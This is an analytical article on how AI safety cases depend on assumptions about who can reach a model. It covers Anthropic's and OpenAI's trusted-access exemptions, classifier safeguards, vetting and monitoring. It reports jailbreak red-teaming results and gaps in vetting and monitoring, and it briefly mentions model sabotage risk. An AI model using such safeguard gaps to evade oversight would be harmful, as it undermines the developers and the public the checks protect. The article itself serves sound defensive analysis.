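# Assumptions about who can reach an AI model, in threat models and safety cases

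## Safety cases, threat models and the ways people reach a model

An access assumption is a premise in a safety argument about who can reach an AI model, in what form and under what checks. AI developers rely on such assumptions whenever they offer some people a less restricted form of a capable model than others get. Those people may be customers who have proved their identity, companies that build products on the model, contractors who help to train it, or the developer's own staff. In each case, the developer reasons roughly that a dangerous ability does little harm as long as the wrong people cannot use it.

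Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a typical arrangement. The two are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), but they differ in the software around it and in who may use it. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic released the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way in June.

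### Safety cases and threat models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated way and setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, assurance had mostly meant following fixed design rules, and critics objected that these rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. With a safety case, reviewers instead presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

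Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch for an AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The arguments break this objective into smaller claims, and evidence such as test results and expert reports supports those claims. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds, including who can access the model. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts a member of staff. A developer who changed either condition would need to re-examine the argument.

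Railways offer an example of the same dependence. An axle counter is a trackside device that counts wheels in and out of a section of line, so that signallers know whether a train is still there. After a fault, staff have to reset it to zero. The manufacturer's argument that the device is safe holds only if nobody resets it before someone has checked that the track is empty. Railway engineers call such conditions safety-related application conditions. If a railway ignores this one, the device may work as designed and still show the line as clear while a train is standing on it.

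Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners think it does. An unexamined statement in a safety case's scope can create false assurance.

A developer needs a threat model to know what the argument must rule out. A threat model describes who might cause harm, what they want, what they can reach and how the harm would happen. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a threat model based on a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts once the novice has spent more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by a particular route. The novice uses an AI assistant through an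 account and has to get past the developer's safeguards to obtain useful answers. Changing only the novice's access would change the threat. With the same money and aim, the novice might face far less resistance on an account borrowed from an approved biology laboratory.

### Two ways to argue that misuse will not happen

A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, or that it is able to but safeguards stop it. The importance of access depends on which argument the developer makes.

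In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) say an inability argument must show that the model can't cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. To support this, a red team (people who play the attacker) designs tasks that anyone causing the harm would have to manage, then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) to do them. If the model still fails, and the red team was as resourceful as real attackers would be, it hardly matters who gets hold of the model.

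The other form of argument relies on measures around the model, so it depends on the setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues therefore ask developers to justify their "deployment assumptions" before analysing the model's behaviour. Their two examples both concern access: that the weights are secure from human actors, and that companies allowed to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service.

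Anthropic uses both forms of argument for the same model, Mythos 5.1. Its CB-1 threshold covers significant help to people with a basic technical background in making and using known chemical or biological weapons. The company treats the model as having that ability and argues from safeguards, which include classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, and security against theft of the weights. It judges the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons and depends on whether the model could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop them. Anthropic argues that the model can't, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. If a thief copied the weights, the CB-1 argument would lose most of its support, while the CB-2 argument would be about as strong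 as before. Anthropic is not certain of its CB-2 judgement, and it restricts some dual-use research biology (work with both peaceful and harmful uses) anyway.

Safeguards are measures that stop a capable model from helping with serious harm. They include trained refusals, monitoring, account bans, know-your-customer checks, which verify who a customer is, and blocking classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and stop those they classify as dangerous. For cybersecurity, Anthropic runs its classifier in two stages. A probe that takes little compute screens all traffic using the model's internal activity, and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block. After a block, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1 on most interfaces. Because the classifier is not part of the model's weights, a developer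 can leave it on for one customer and switch it off for another, who then has an unguarded configuration, a version of the model with some safeguards relaxed or removed.

Writers disagree about how to classify trained refusals. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups refusal with inability as intrinsic to the system, and contrasts both with outside controls. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues list refusal training among the safeguards. Classing refusals as a safeguard is more useful for questions of access, because someone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

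### The routes to one model

An access path is a route by which a person or program can send requests to a model. A widely used model has many access paths, and the safeguards differ between them. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual developers depart from it.

| Access path | Who is on the other end | Safeguards that usually apply |
|---|---|---|
| Public app | Anyone who opens an account | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring and bans, plus the developer's standing instructions to the model |
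| API, an interface for programs | Programmers and companies with a key and a means of payment | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring and bans; the customer writes the standing instructions |
| Cloud platform | Customers of a cloud company that offers the model | Much as for the API, but the cloud company manages the accounts |
| Operator's product | The operator's own users, whom the developer often cannot identify | Those of the API, plus whatever the operator adds |
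| Trusted access programme | People and organisations the developer has approved | Refusals and monitoring; some classifiers are off |
| Contractor platform | Workers who rate the model's answers or try to break its safeguards | Contracts and the platform's own checks; the model may be an unfinished version |
| Evaluator access | Outside testers, such as government institutes | Contracts and agreed test conditions; sometimes no refusals or classifiers |
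| Internal use | Staff, and AI agents that work for them | Staff logins, permissions and monitoring; often fewer classifiers |
| The weights themselves | Whoever has a copy of the files | None that the developer can enforce |

An operator is a business that builds a product on a developer's model and serves it to its own users. Operators, like other business customers, tend to receive the model without the safety argument behind it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that share a workspace with people. They conclude that such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, which it could use within its own safety case, and that frontier developers do not currently make these available.

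Several of these paths can lead to the same configuration. Anthropic limits direct use of Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, but the model also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Every customer on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Claude Security. Crowd workers test Anthropic's models through outside data-work platforms. External evaluators receive versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. A claim about who can reach a model therefore has to hold for each path, and the vetting programme is evidence only about direct use.

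### The plain form of the argument

Most arguments from access can be reduced to the claim that if only group G can reach configuration C, the risk is below T, where T is the threshold in the safety case's objective. For Mythos 5.1 with relaxed biology safeguards, G would be the people Anthropic has approved through its Life Sciences Verification Program, plus the staff, testers and others who have access to the model for other reasons.

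The developer must show both that the risk stays below T when G has the model, including any careless or malicious members of G, and that only G can reach C. Each claim needs its own evidence. A test of the model's skill in virology helps establish what C could do in somebody's hands, but not who can reach it. Establishing that requires tests of the vetting, the logins and the servers.

If outsiders do get in, the argument no longer supports any risk figure, and the developer needs a new estimate for the larger group. The risk is not necessarily above T. The new estimate might be barely higher, if the newcomer is a student using a supervisor's account, or much higher.

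A server recognises accounts and keys, whereas a risk estimate concerns people and their intentions. Every assumption about access therefore needs some way to connect the two, and a login gives only limited information about who is using the model and why.

### Is safety a property of the model?

All this assumes that the setting matters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) gave the best-known argument that it does in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, one can't ask whether a model is safe without first specifying a context. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, about an urgent deadline, for example. The malicious part is the linked web page or the attachment, which the model writing the text has no access to. So a model can be made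 to refuse all phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails at all.

They made the same point about biology. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns bioengineering in general, so a model would have to refuse the whole field to be certain of not helping. Anthropic partly does this in 2026. It blocks much legitimate dual-use biology for the general public, then lifts some of the blocks for researchers it has vetted. Vetting supplies some of the context that the request lacks, but this approach depends on the vetting being right.

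Without such a check, the context has to come from the request itself, where a user can easily misrepresent it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its recent models. Anthropic's classifiers rely partly on indirect signs of who is asking. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for anyone, but not in compiled programs, on the reasoning that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. This is a sensible guess, but it will sometimes block defenders and sometimes help attackers.

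Narayanan and Kapoor themselves put little weight on gates. They wanted most defences downstream, such as email scanners that catch phishing whoever wrote it. They saw an advantage in keeping models on the developer's servers, since an analyst can judge an account by hundreds of requests instead of one, but noted that developers had published little about how well such monitoring worked. They also limited their claim to misuse and allowed exceptions even there. Sexual images of children, for example, are harmful in any context, so a model should refuse to make them.

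The essay's title claims more than its text does, and several replies focused on this. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, answered that some interventions make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, complained that it conflated the claim that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety with the claim that they cannot pose a safety issue. Only the first claim follows from the phishing example.

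Better evidence for the reply came later, from work on training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposed removing dangerous material from the data before training, as a safeguard that survives tampering even when the weights are public. The research group EleutherAI explained that someone who wants a bomb gains little from a model that never refuses if the model never learned how bombs are made. Where this works, the developer can again make an inability argument, and who has access matters much less for that particular harm.

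Anthropic filtered the training data of a medium-sized model and tested the model on questions about harmful capabilities, where guessing would score 25%. The score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on ordinary benchmarks, so filtering removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing. A model with search tools may also be able to look up some of what its training left out.

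Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort controls on a model's capabilities by whether they act on the training data, the weights, or the system around the model. Checks on who is asking are in the third group. They give no protection once a copy of the weights is outside that system, but only this group of controls can treat a vaccine researcher and an impostor differently when both type the same question.

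## Where an assumption about access enters a safety argument

An assumption about access can enter a safety argument at four points. A developer decides which attackers to consider, which version of the model to assess, and which users to relax safeguards for. It also usually assumes that it can revoke someone's access before they do serious harm. All four appear in documents Anthropic has published since 2025.

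The clearest example is the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Like the 5.1 pair that followed in September, the two models had the same weights. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on rival frontier models. Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted organisations that defend critical software, and Anthropic lifted the safeguards that would have hindered their work.

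In one test for the June system card, Anthropic gave its models crashes that an earlier model had found in part of the Firefox browser, and asked for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Mythos 5 without safeguards produced one in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. A member of the public who tried this with Fable 5 should get a result near the lower figure, because Opus 4.8 usually takes over when the classifiers block a request. The success rate a user gets therefore depends on those classifiers and on the list of people who are exempt from them.

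### Which attackers count

A threat model always excludes some possible attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes stricter protections, known as ASL-3, that the company first switched on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic aimed to stop criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and "basic insiders" from stealing the model's weights. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically from its threat model.

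Anthropic distinguishes "basic" from "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. An unskilled engineer with the right permissions therefore counts as sophisticated, and the ASL-3 argument does not cover that engineer.

Anthropic relied on an inability argument to leave targeted state attacks out of scope. It expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm.

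By June 2026 this argument no longer fitted the model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that a determined, sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to its biology abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. The company kept its ASL-3 security controls and gave new reasons for accepting the risk. It did not believe that states were prioritising such attempts, or that the risk of such access was higher than for other models on the market. The argument now depends partly on a judgement about states' priorities, for which Anthropic gives no evidence.

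The size of a release also changes which dangers a developer considers. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners in April 2026, its analysis of harm from the model's own misbehaviour left out the risks that the model might sabotage research at other AI companies or undermine decisions in major governments. Anthropic included both risks once Fable 5 was open to the public. One factor it lists as mitigating the risk of sabotage at other companies is that its terms of service forbid other developers from using Claude to build frontier models. But elsewhere in the June card, it explains that it added classifiers for such work to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms", so it evidently recognises that the terms alone won't stop everyone.

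### Which version of the model gets assessed

A developer with two configurations has to choose which one to use for each test. In June, Anthropic ran all its tests of cybersecurity ability on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. This is the right choice for assessing the risk from vetted partners, because it tests what they have. Anthropic reported no such scores for Fable 5, the public configuration. It inferred that Fable 5 offers no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently on every test. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after the model had worked for an average of 27 turns.

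The inference also requires the classifiers to hold up against people who are trying to defeat them, and Anthropic tested this at length:

- A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Entrants found two jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards), each for a single task, and none that worked across most tasks.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak for single questions on Fable 5. After about two more days it could sometimes get the model through several malicious steps, but not reliably through a long task.
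- Anthropic's own automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards.

Everyone in these tests started with access to a guarded model and tried to get past the guard. Nobody applied to Project Glasswing under a false identity or tried to take over a partner's account. An attacker who succeeded at either would have had the 88.4% model without needing a jailbreak.

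Anthropic's listed protections against known chemical and biological weapons include access controls. The company lists "access controls for guard exemptions", a bug bounty (rewards for people who report flaws) with threat intelligence, and rapid responses to jailbreaks, as well as the classifiers and weight security that it also cites for the later model, Mythos 5.1. It rates the risk as low but not negligible for both models. For novel weapons, it added classifiers on frontier biology research and planned a trusted access programme for vetted biologists. It rates that risk as low, but higher than for any previous model and very uncertain. It rates the risk of harm from the model's own misbehaviour as "very low". The card's summary originally listed this risk as "low", which Anthropic corrected on 25 June.

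Each of these ratings covers the release as a whole. Anthropic doesn't rate the risks posed by the public and by exempt users separately, so a reader can't work out how much risk a failure of the exemption checks would add.

Some safety conclusions about a restricted model don't depend on who can access it. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, but wrote in the model's system card that the risk from novel biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, so a failure of vetting would not undermine that claim. Anthropic adds in a footnote that the decision to restrict the model did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. For the hacking risk, the policy apparently set no standard that the vetting had to meet.

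### Exemptions for trusted users

Some legitimate work needs answers that the classifiers block. Under the 2025 ASL-3 rules, Anthropic could exempt a customer from certain classifiers if the two had an established relationship and the customer passed checks on its legitimacy, basic security measures and past compliance with the usage policy. Anthropic would continue to monitor the customer and could switch the classifiers back on.

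Anthropic's policy required it to demonstrate, before giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the entry for this condition refers to a two-sentence section, which explains that some users are exempt and that the company vets them manually. The report later considers a "threat variant" in which an attacker gains approval as a trusted customer or exploits one, for example by stealing a key. Anthropic calls this unlikely, citing its vetting and monitoring of exempt customers, the security it requires of them, and its monitoring for leaked keys.

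The same report gives far more detailed evidence for the classifiers. In a public challenge against an earlier version, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and only four did so on all eight, each needing an estimated 33 hours or more. The report gives no comparable evidence for the vetting, such as a trial with fake applicants or a count of rejected ones. Anthropic removed sensitive material before publishing, so it may have run tests that it did not disclose, but an outside reader cannot check whether the assurance is equivalent.

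The exempt group has since become large. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives the numbers:

- One life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions.
- A few hundred other users had exemptions.
- On the US government's classified networks, Anthropic was willing to serve its models without classifiers to as many authorised users as it had capacity for. Millions of people hold the necessary clearances.

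Anthropic now called abuse of an exemption "unlikely, though not implausible", which is slightly more cautious than its 2025 wording. It also expected to grant more exemptions over time.

In November 2025 Anthropic also changed what an approval covers. It had previously exempted large organisations as a whole, but now exempts individual employees who can show that they need it, while still reviewing the organisation's security. The older arrangement assumed that the employees of a trustworthy company are trustworthy too, although the 2025 reports did not state this. In a large group, that assumption may fail even if very few people would misuse an exemption. If one employee in 10,000 would do so, a group of 10,000 has about a 63% chance of including at least one such person.

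Anthropic relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards for every Mythos Preview partner. According to the system card, classifiers monitored the partners' use for three categories of suspicious requests: prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, where Anthropic expected harmless use to be very rare; high-risk dual uses such as developing exploits; and ordinary dual uses such as finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not block requests in any of these categories, so that trusted defenders could use the model freely.

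This is a good reason to allow exploits and vulnerability research, which defenders need, but a weaker reason to allow worms. If almost nobody has a legitimate use for a worm, blocking worms would have hindered the partners little, although a classifier that mistook ordinary exploit research for worm-writing would still have slowed them down. Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses in models for general release. The biology classifiers stayed on for Mythos Preview, with separate controls on who could be exempt. Someone who stole a partner's account would therefore have gained the model's hacking abilities, but not its biology abilities unless the account also had that exemption.

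OpenAI has used a similar approach. In April it was preparing a comparable model for a small set of companies in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) lists access restrictions alongside security, monitoring and safety training. It presents the restrictions as a way to reduce exposure, because fewer attackers get a chance to extract a dangerous ability if only vetted groups can use it, and only for certain purposes. On this view, a restriction can be worth having even if it sometimes fails.

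However, whether vetting reduces exposure depends on the alternative. Releasing Mythos 5 to approved partners exposes far fewer people to it than releasing it to everyone would, but more than releasing only Fable 5 would. People who call the programme a restriction are making the first comparison, and those who call it an exemption are making the second. Anyone who credits vetting with lowering the risk in a safety argument should therefore state which alternative they mean.

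### Taking access back in time

A developer that monitors trusted users instead of blocking them has to be able to stop misuse before the harm is done. It therefore assumes that *d* + *r* < *h*, where *d* is the time it needs to notice the misuse, *r* is the time it needs to stop it, and *h* is how long the attacker needs the model.

Anthropic gave estimates for two of these in 2025. It put *h* at weeks or months, because it expected a novice to need dozens of answers over a long project. It put *r* at one to ten days for an ordinary fix to the classifiers, and at weeks to months for a deeper flaw. Retraining a classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one or two hours, but deploying it can take days. For ordinary fixes, these estimates leave a comfortable margin if Anthropic notices the problem quickly.

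They describe jailbreaks, though, not misused exemptions. Anthropic should be able to stop misuse of an exemption faster than a jailbreak, since it only has to close an account or switch the classifiers back on. But it may take longer to notice the misuse, and it published no estimate of *d* for exempt users. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys, especially those from exempt organisations. These searches could find a key that a thief offers for sale, but probably not one that the thief keeps and uses.

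In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring, the slower analysis of past conversations, because the results were not actionable enough. It had called this monitoring an important backstop the year before. In the same report, Anthropic still cites monitoring of trusted customers as a reason to think that misuse of exemptions is unlikely, and it does not explain in the published text how this is consistent with de-emphasizing offline monitoring. Monitoring is even harder on classified government networks. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that it has limited visibility into how governments use its models.

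The estimate of *r* also turned out to be optimistic. The jailbreaks that bug hunters and outside testers reported privately took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped, though it did not publish how long. Public jailbreaks were less of a problem than it had predicted, and it knew of none in the months after May 2025 that worked across most dangerous questions.

The value of *h* is the least certain. Anthropic concedes that a novice might obtain a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out without the model, in which case cutting off access afterwards achieves nothing. The margin is probably thinner for hacking than for biology, because an exploit is code that keeps working after the developer has closed the account used to produce it.

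### What developers state and what they test

Developers are largely open about these assumptions. Anthropic names the abuse of trusted-user exemptions as a way its safeguards could fail, publishes how many exemptions it has granted, and discloses that it did not block Mythos Preview's partners. Google DeepMind openly includes access restrictions in its strategy, but that document is a general research plan and shouldn't be expected to contain test results for a particular product. Anthropic's documents do concern particular products, and they include most of the important assumptions but no published test of them.

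| Kind | Assumption | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and tested | The public cannot get Mythos-level hacking help from Fable 5 | Extensive attacks on the classifiers, with some partial successes |
| Stated and tested | The biology classifiers block the same content on Anthropic's own service, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud | Regular runs of identical test prompts on all three |
| Stated but untested | Vetting keeps hostile people from getting exemptions | A description of the checks |
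| Stated but untested | Anthropic will notice if someone steals or misuses an exempt account | A description of the monitoring |
| Stated but untested | States are not prioritising theft of the model's biology abilities | Anthropic's judgement |
| Unstated | Everyone in an approved organisation deserves the exemption (until November 2025) | None |
| Unstated | The classifiers are on along every other path where they should be | None |

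The UK institute's jailbreaks show that Anthropic's assumption about its classifiers is partly false, but testing has given the company a rough idea of how much effort it takes to get past them. Anthropic has published no such estimate for its vetting, although its untested assumption about vetting may well be true.

Unstated assumptions are harder to find, and outsiders tend to learn of them when a developer changes a rule or reports a failure. The premise about employees became visible when Anthropic began to approve people individually. The premise about other paths became visible in August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that contractors' conversations had run without the biology classifiers for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those months must have included February, when Anthropic described its regular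 checks that the classifiers worked the same way on all three platforms.

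## Vetted users: what identity checks establish and what they miss

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how it vets users for its trusted access programme for cybersecurity. It called the programme Trusted Access for Cyber in May 2026 and now runs it as part of Daybreak, its range of security products. The programme responds to complaints from people who defend computer systems, many of whom were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

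### From application to removal

A company that wants access goes through five steps, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes:

1. An administrator at the company submits a form about the company and the security work it wants to do.
2. Persona, an identity-verification firm, runs a Know Your Business check, which is a know-your-customer check for companies.
3. OpenAI reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable, and decides which tier of access to offer.
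4. The company's own administrator switches the access on for chosen employees or internal projects. It is off until then.
5. Those employees use the model with fewer refusals, on systems that the company owns or has permission to test, while OpenAI monitors for misuse.

Individuals follow a shorter route. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, register a physical security key and pass an identity check. If they later turn off the required security settings, OpenAI can withdraw its approval, and they have to verify their identity again and may not pass. Support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy makes it harder for an impostor to learn what to fake, but leaves an honest applicant little way to correct a mistake.

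### What approval unlocks

In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access:

| Level | Intended users | What OpenAI relaxed | What the model or its safeguards still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Nothing | Working exploits, even for some published flaws |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware, taking compiled programs apart, testing patches | Stealing credentials, hiding on or keeping hold of a hacked machine, deploying malware, attacking other people's systems |
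| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller set of approved partners | Authorised attacks on live systems, as in penetration testing | Some advanced requests, such as a tool to get past the Mac's password store |

OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It had trained the model mainly to refuse less.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how much depends on the vetting. A user asks the model to exploit a known flaw on a live website and run a harmless command there. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to help check systems the user owns, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack. In a penetration test, the website's owner has agreed to this, but without that agreement it is usually a crime. The request contains an address but no evidence of consent, so OpenAI's earlier check on the user has to substitute for it.

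In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers around general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. For OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company measured how often each version answered advanced hacking requests, such as requests to bypass a login or chain several exploits together:

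| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures measure willingness, not ability, so they don't show that approving the wrong person for Blue hardly matters. On ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard limit of 300 turns. The Blue version can therefore write serious exploits, and does so in at least some settings. A hostile person with Blue access would still face the model's trained refusals, but not the classifiers that normally back them up.

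GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cyber abilities first, followed by Blue users.

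OpenAI has since published stricter rules than that plan. Blue users get standard safeguards on Astra unless their organisation also has Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra always requires Red, and individuals can't apply for Red. GPT-6 Cyber, the security model that OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced on 5 November, needs a separate approval on top of Red. OpenAI is still working to give Blue users Astra with relaxed safeguards. More vetting makes sense as models improve, because each mistaken approval can do more damage.

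### Four things a check can establish

A check on a user might establish that the person is who they claim to be, that they belong to the organisation they name, that their purpose is legitimate, or that they will stay trustworthy. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. An employee of a real security firm who plans to sell exploits to criminals would pass an identity check and an employment check. The table compares what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their programmes.

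| Programme | Identity | Membership | Purpose | Continued trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, individuals | Identity check and physical key | Not needed | The applicant's own account, plus a legal promise | Monitoring; approval can lapse if security settings change |
| Daybreak, organisations | Persona checks the company | The company's administrator picks the users | Form and suitability review | Monitoring by OpenAI; the company manages its users |
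| Project Glasswing | Anthropic selects the organisations | No published check on individuals | Inferred from the software the partner maintains | Monitoring, without blocking hacking requests on Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic's classifier exemptions | Anthropic reviews the organisation | Approval of individual employees since November 2025 | The employee has to show a need | Monitoring; Anthropic can restore the classifiers |

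OpenAI has tightened its checks on individuals' logins the most. From 1 June 2026, it required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to have a phishing-resistant login. A thief who tricks someone into typing a password on a fake website can reuse it on the real one. A security key prevents this by signing a message that works only for the real website, and the secret it signs with never leaves the key. OpenAI made physical security keys compulsory for individual Daybreak accounts from September and gave existing users until 1 October to comply.

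Using the key is good evidence that someone has the same key OpenAI registered earlier. It doesn't indicate whether OpenAI was right to approve that person, and it can't stop a genuine user from lending or selling access.

In May, organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on system, which lets staff use one company login for many services, already included phishing-resistant authentication. Relying on the word of the party being vetted may be reasonable for a large bank with a good security team, but a safety case should record the attestation as the customer's statement, not as something OpenAI verified.

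OpenAI now requires organisations to enforce single sign-on for Red, and by default accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved IP addresses. Its onboarding guide does not list a physical security key among the requirements for employees. A freelance researcher on Blue may therefore face a stricter login rule than an employee using Red's far more permissive models.

Blue access can also give an employee of a Red-approved company the relaxed version of Astra, and the company's own administrator decides who gets it. OpenAI relies on the company to choose well, much as Anthropic did when it exempted whole organisations.

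Purpose is harder to verify than identity or employment. OpenAI wrote in May that expanding access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check helps only with the first. For the other two, OpenAI relies on the application, its monitoring, and rules that forbid resale and work on systems without permission. A signed promise to follow those rules deters people with a job or reputation to lose and gives OpenAI grounds to act against them later, but it would not deter a committed criminal.

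The way Anthropic selects partners for Project Glasswing gives it some evidence of their purpose. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the project began with about 50 organisations in April and added about 150 in June, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Such an organisation has a legitimate use for a model that finds vulnerabilities. But Anthropic chose these partners for their importance, which doesn't show what each employee intends.

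Knowing each partner well also gets harder as a programme grows. Daybreak already has thousands of users across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber tools.

Nobody can verify at the time of approval that a person will stay trustworthy, so developers have to monitor users afterwards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it judges to be higher-risk. This lets OpenAI restrict a user it doubts without closing the account, which is useful because it will often have suspicions it is far from proving.

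### How vetting performs in practice

OpenAI, like Anthropic, appears to have published no undercover test of its vetting. The closest evidence about Daybreak's error rate comes from a technical fault that OpenAI found in its verification process. OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told those users to apply again. It did not disclose how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in people who should have failed.

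Users described what seems to be the same fault in August, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum. One had held approved access for more than a month, lost it, applied again as instructed, and was told that they were ineligible or that OpenAI could not verify their identity. If this account is accurate, OpenAI reached opposite conclusions about the same person within weeks. Either decision may have been a mistake, or the criteria may have changed in between. A few forum complaints are not enough to establish which explanation is right or how often such reversals happen.

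Researchers and auditors have tested vetting much more directly in other fields, by posing as customers.

In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman describe the largest test of whether firms that set up companies check their clients' identities. They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. International standards require the firms to establish who the real owner is, but 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. Reminding firms of the standards did not make them more likely to comply.

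This result applies poorly to a developer that runs a single central process and would suffer badly from a scandal. The firms in the study were numerous, often small, and earned a fee from each client they accepted, so the result is more relevant to access through resellers or other intermediaries with similar incentives. The researchers also measured only whether firms asked for documents, so their figures don't show how well a careful firm would spot forged ones.

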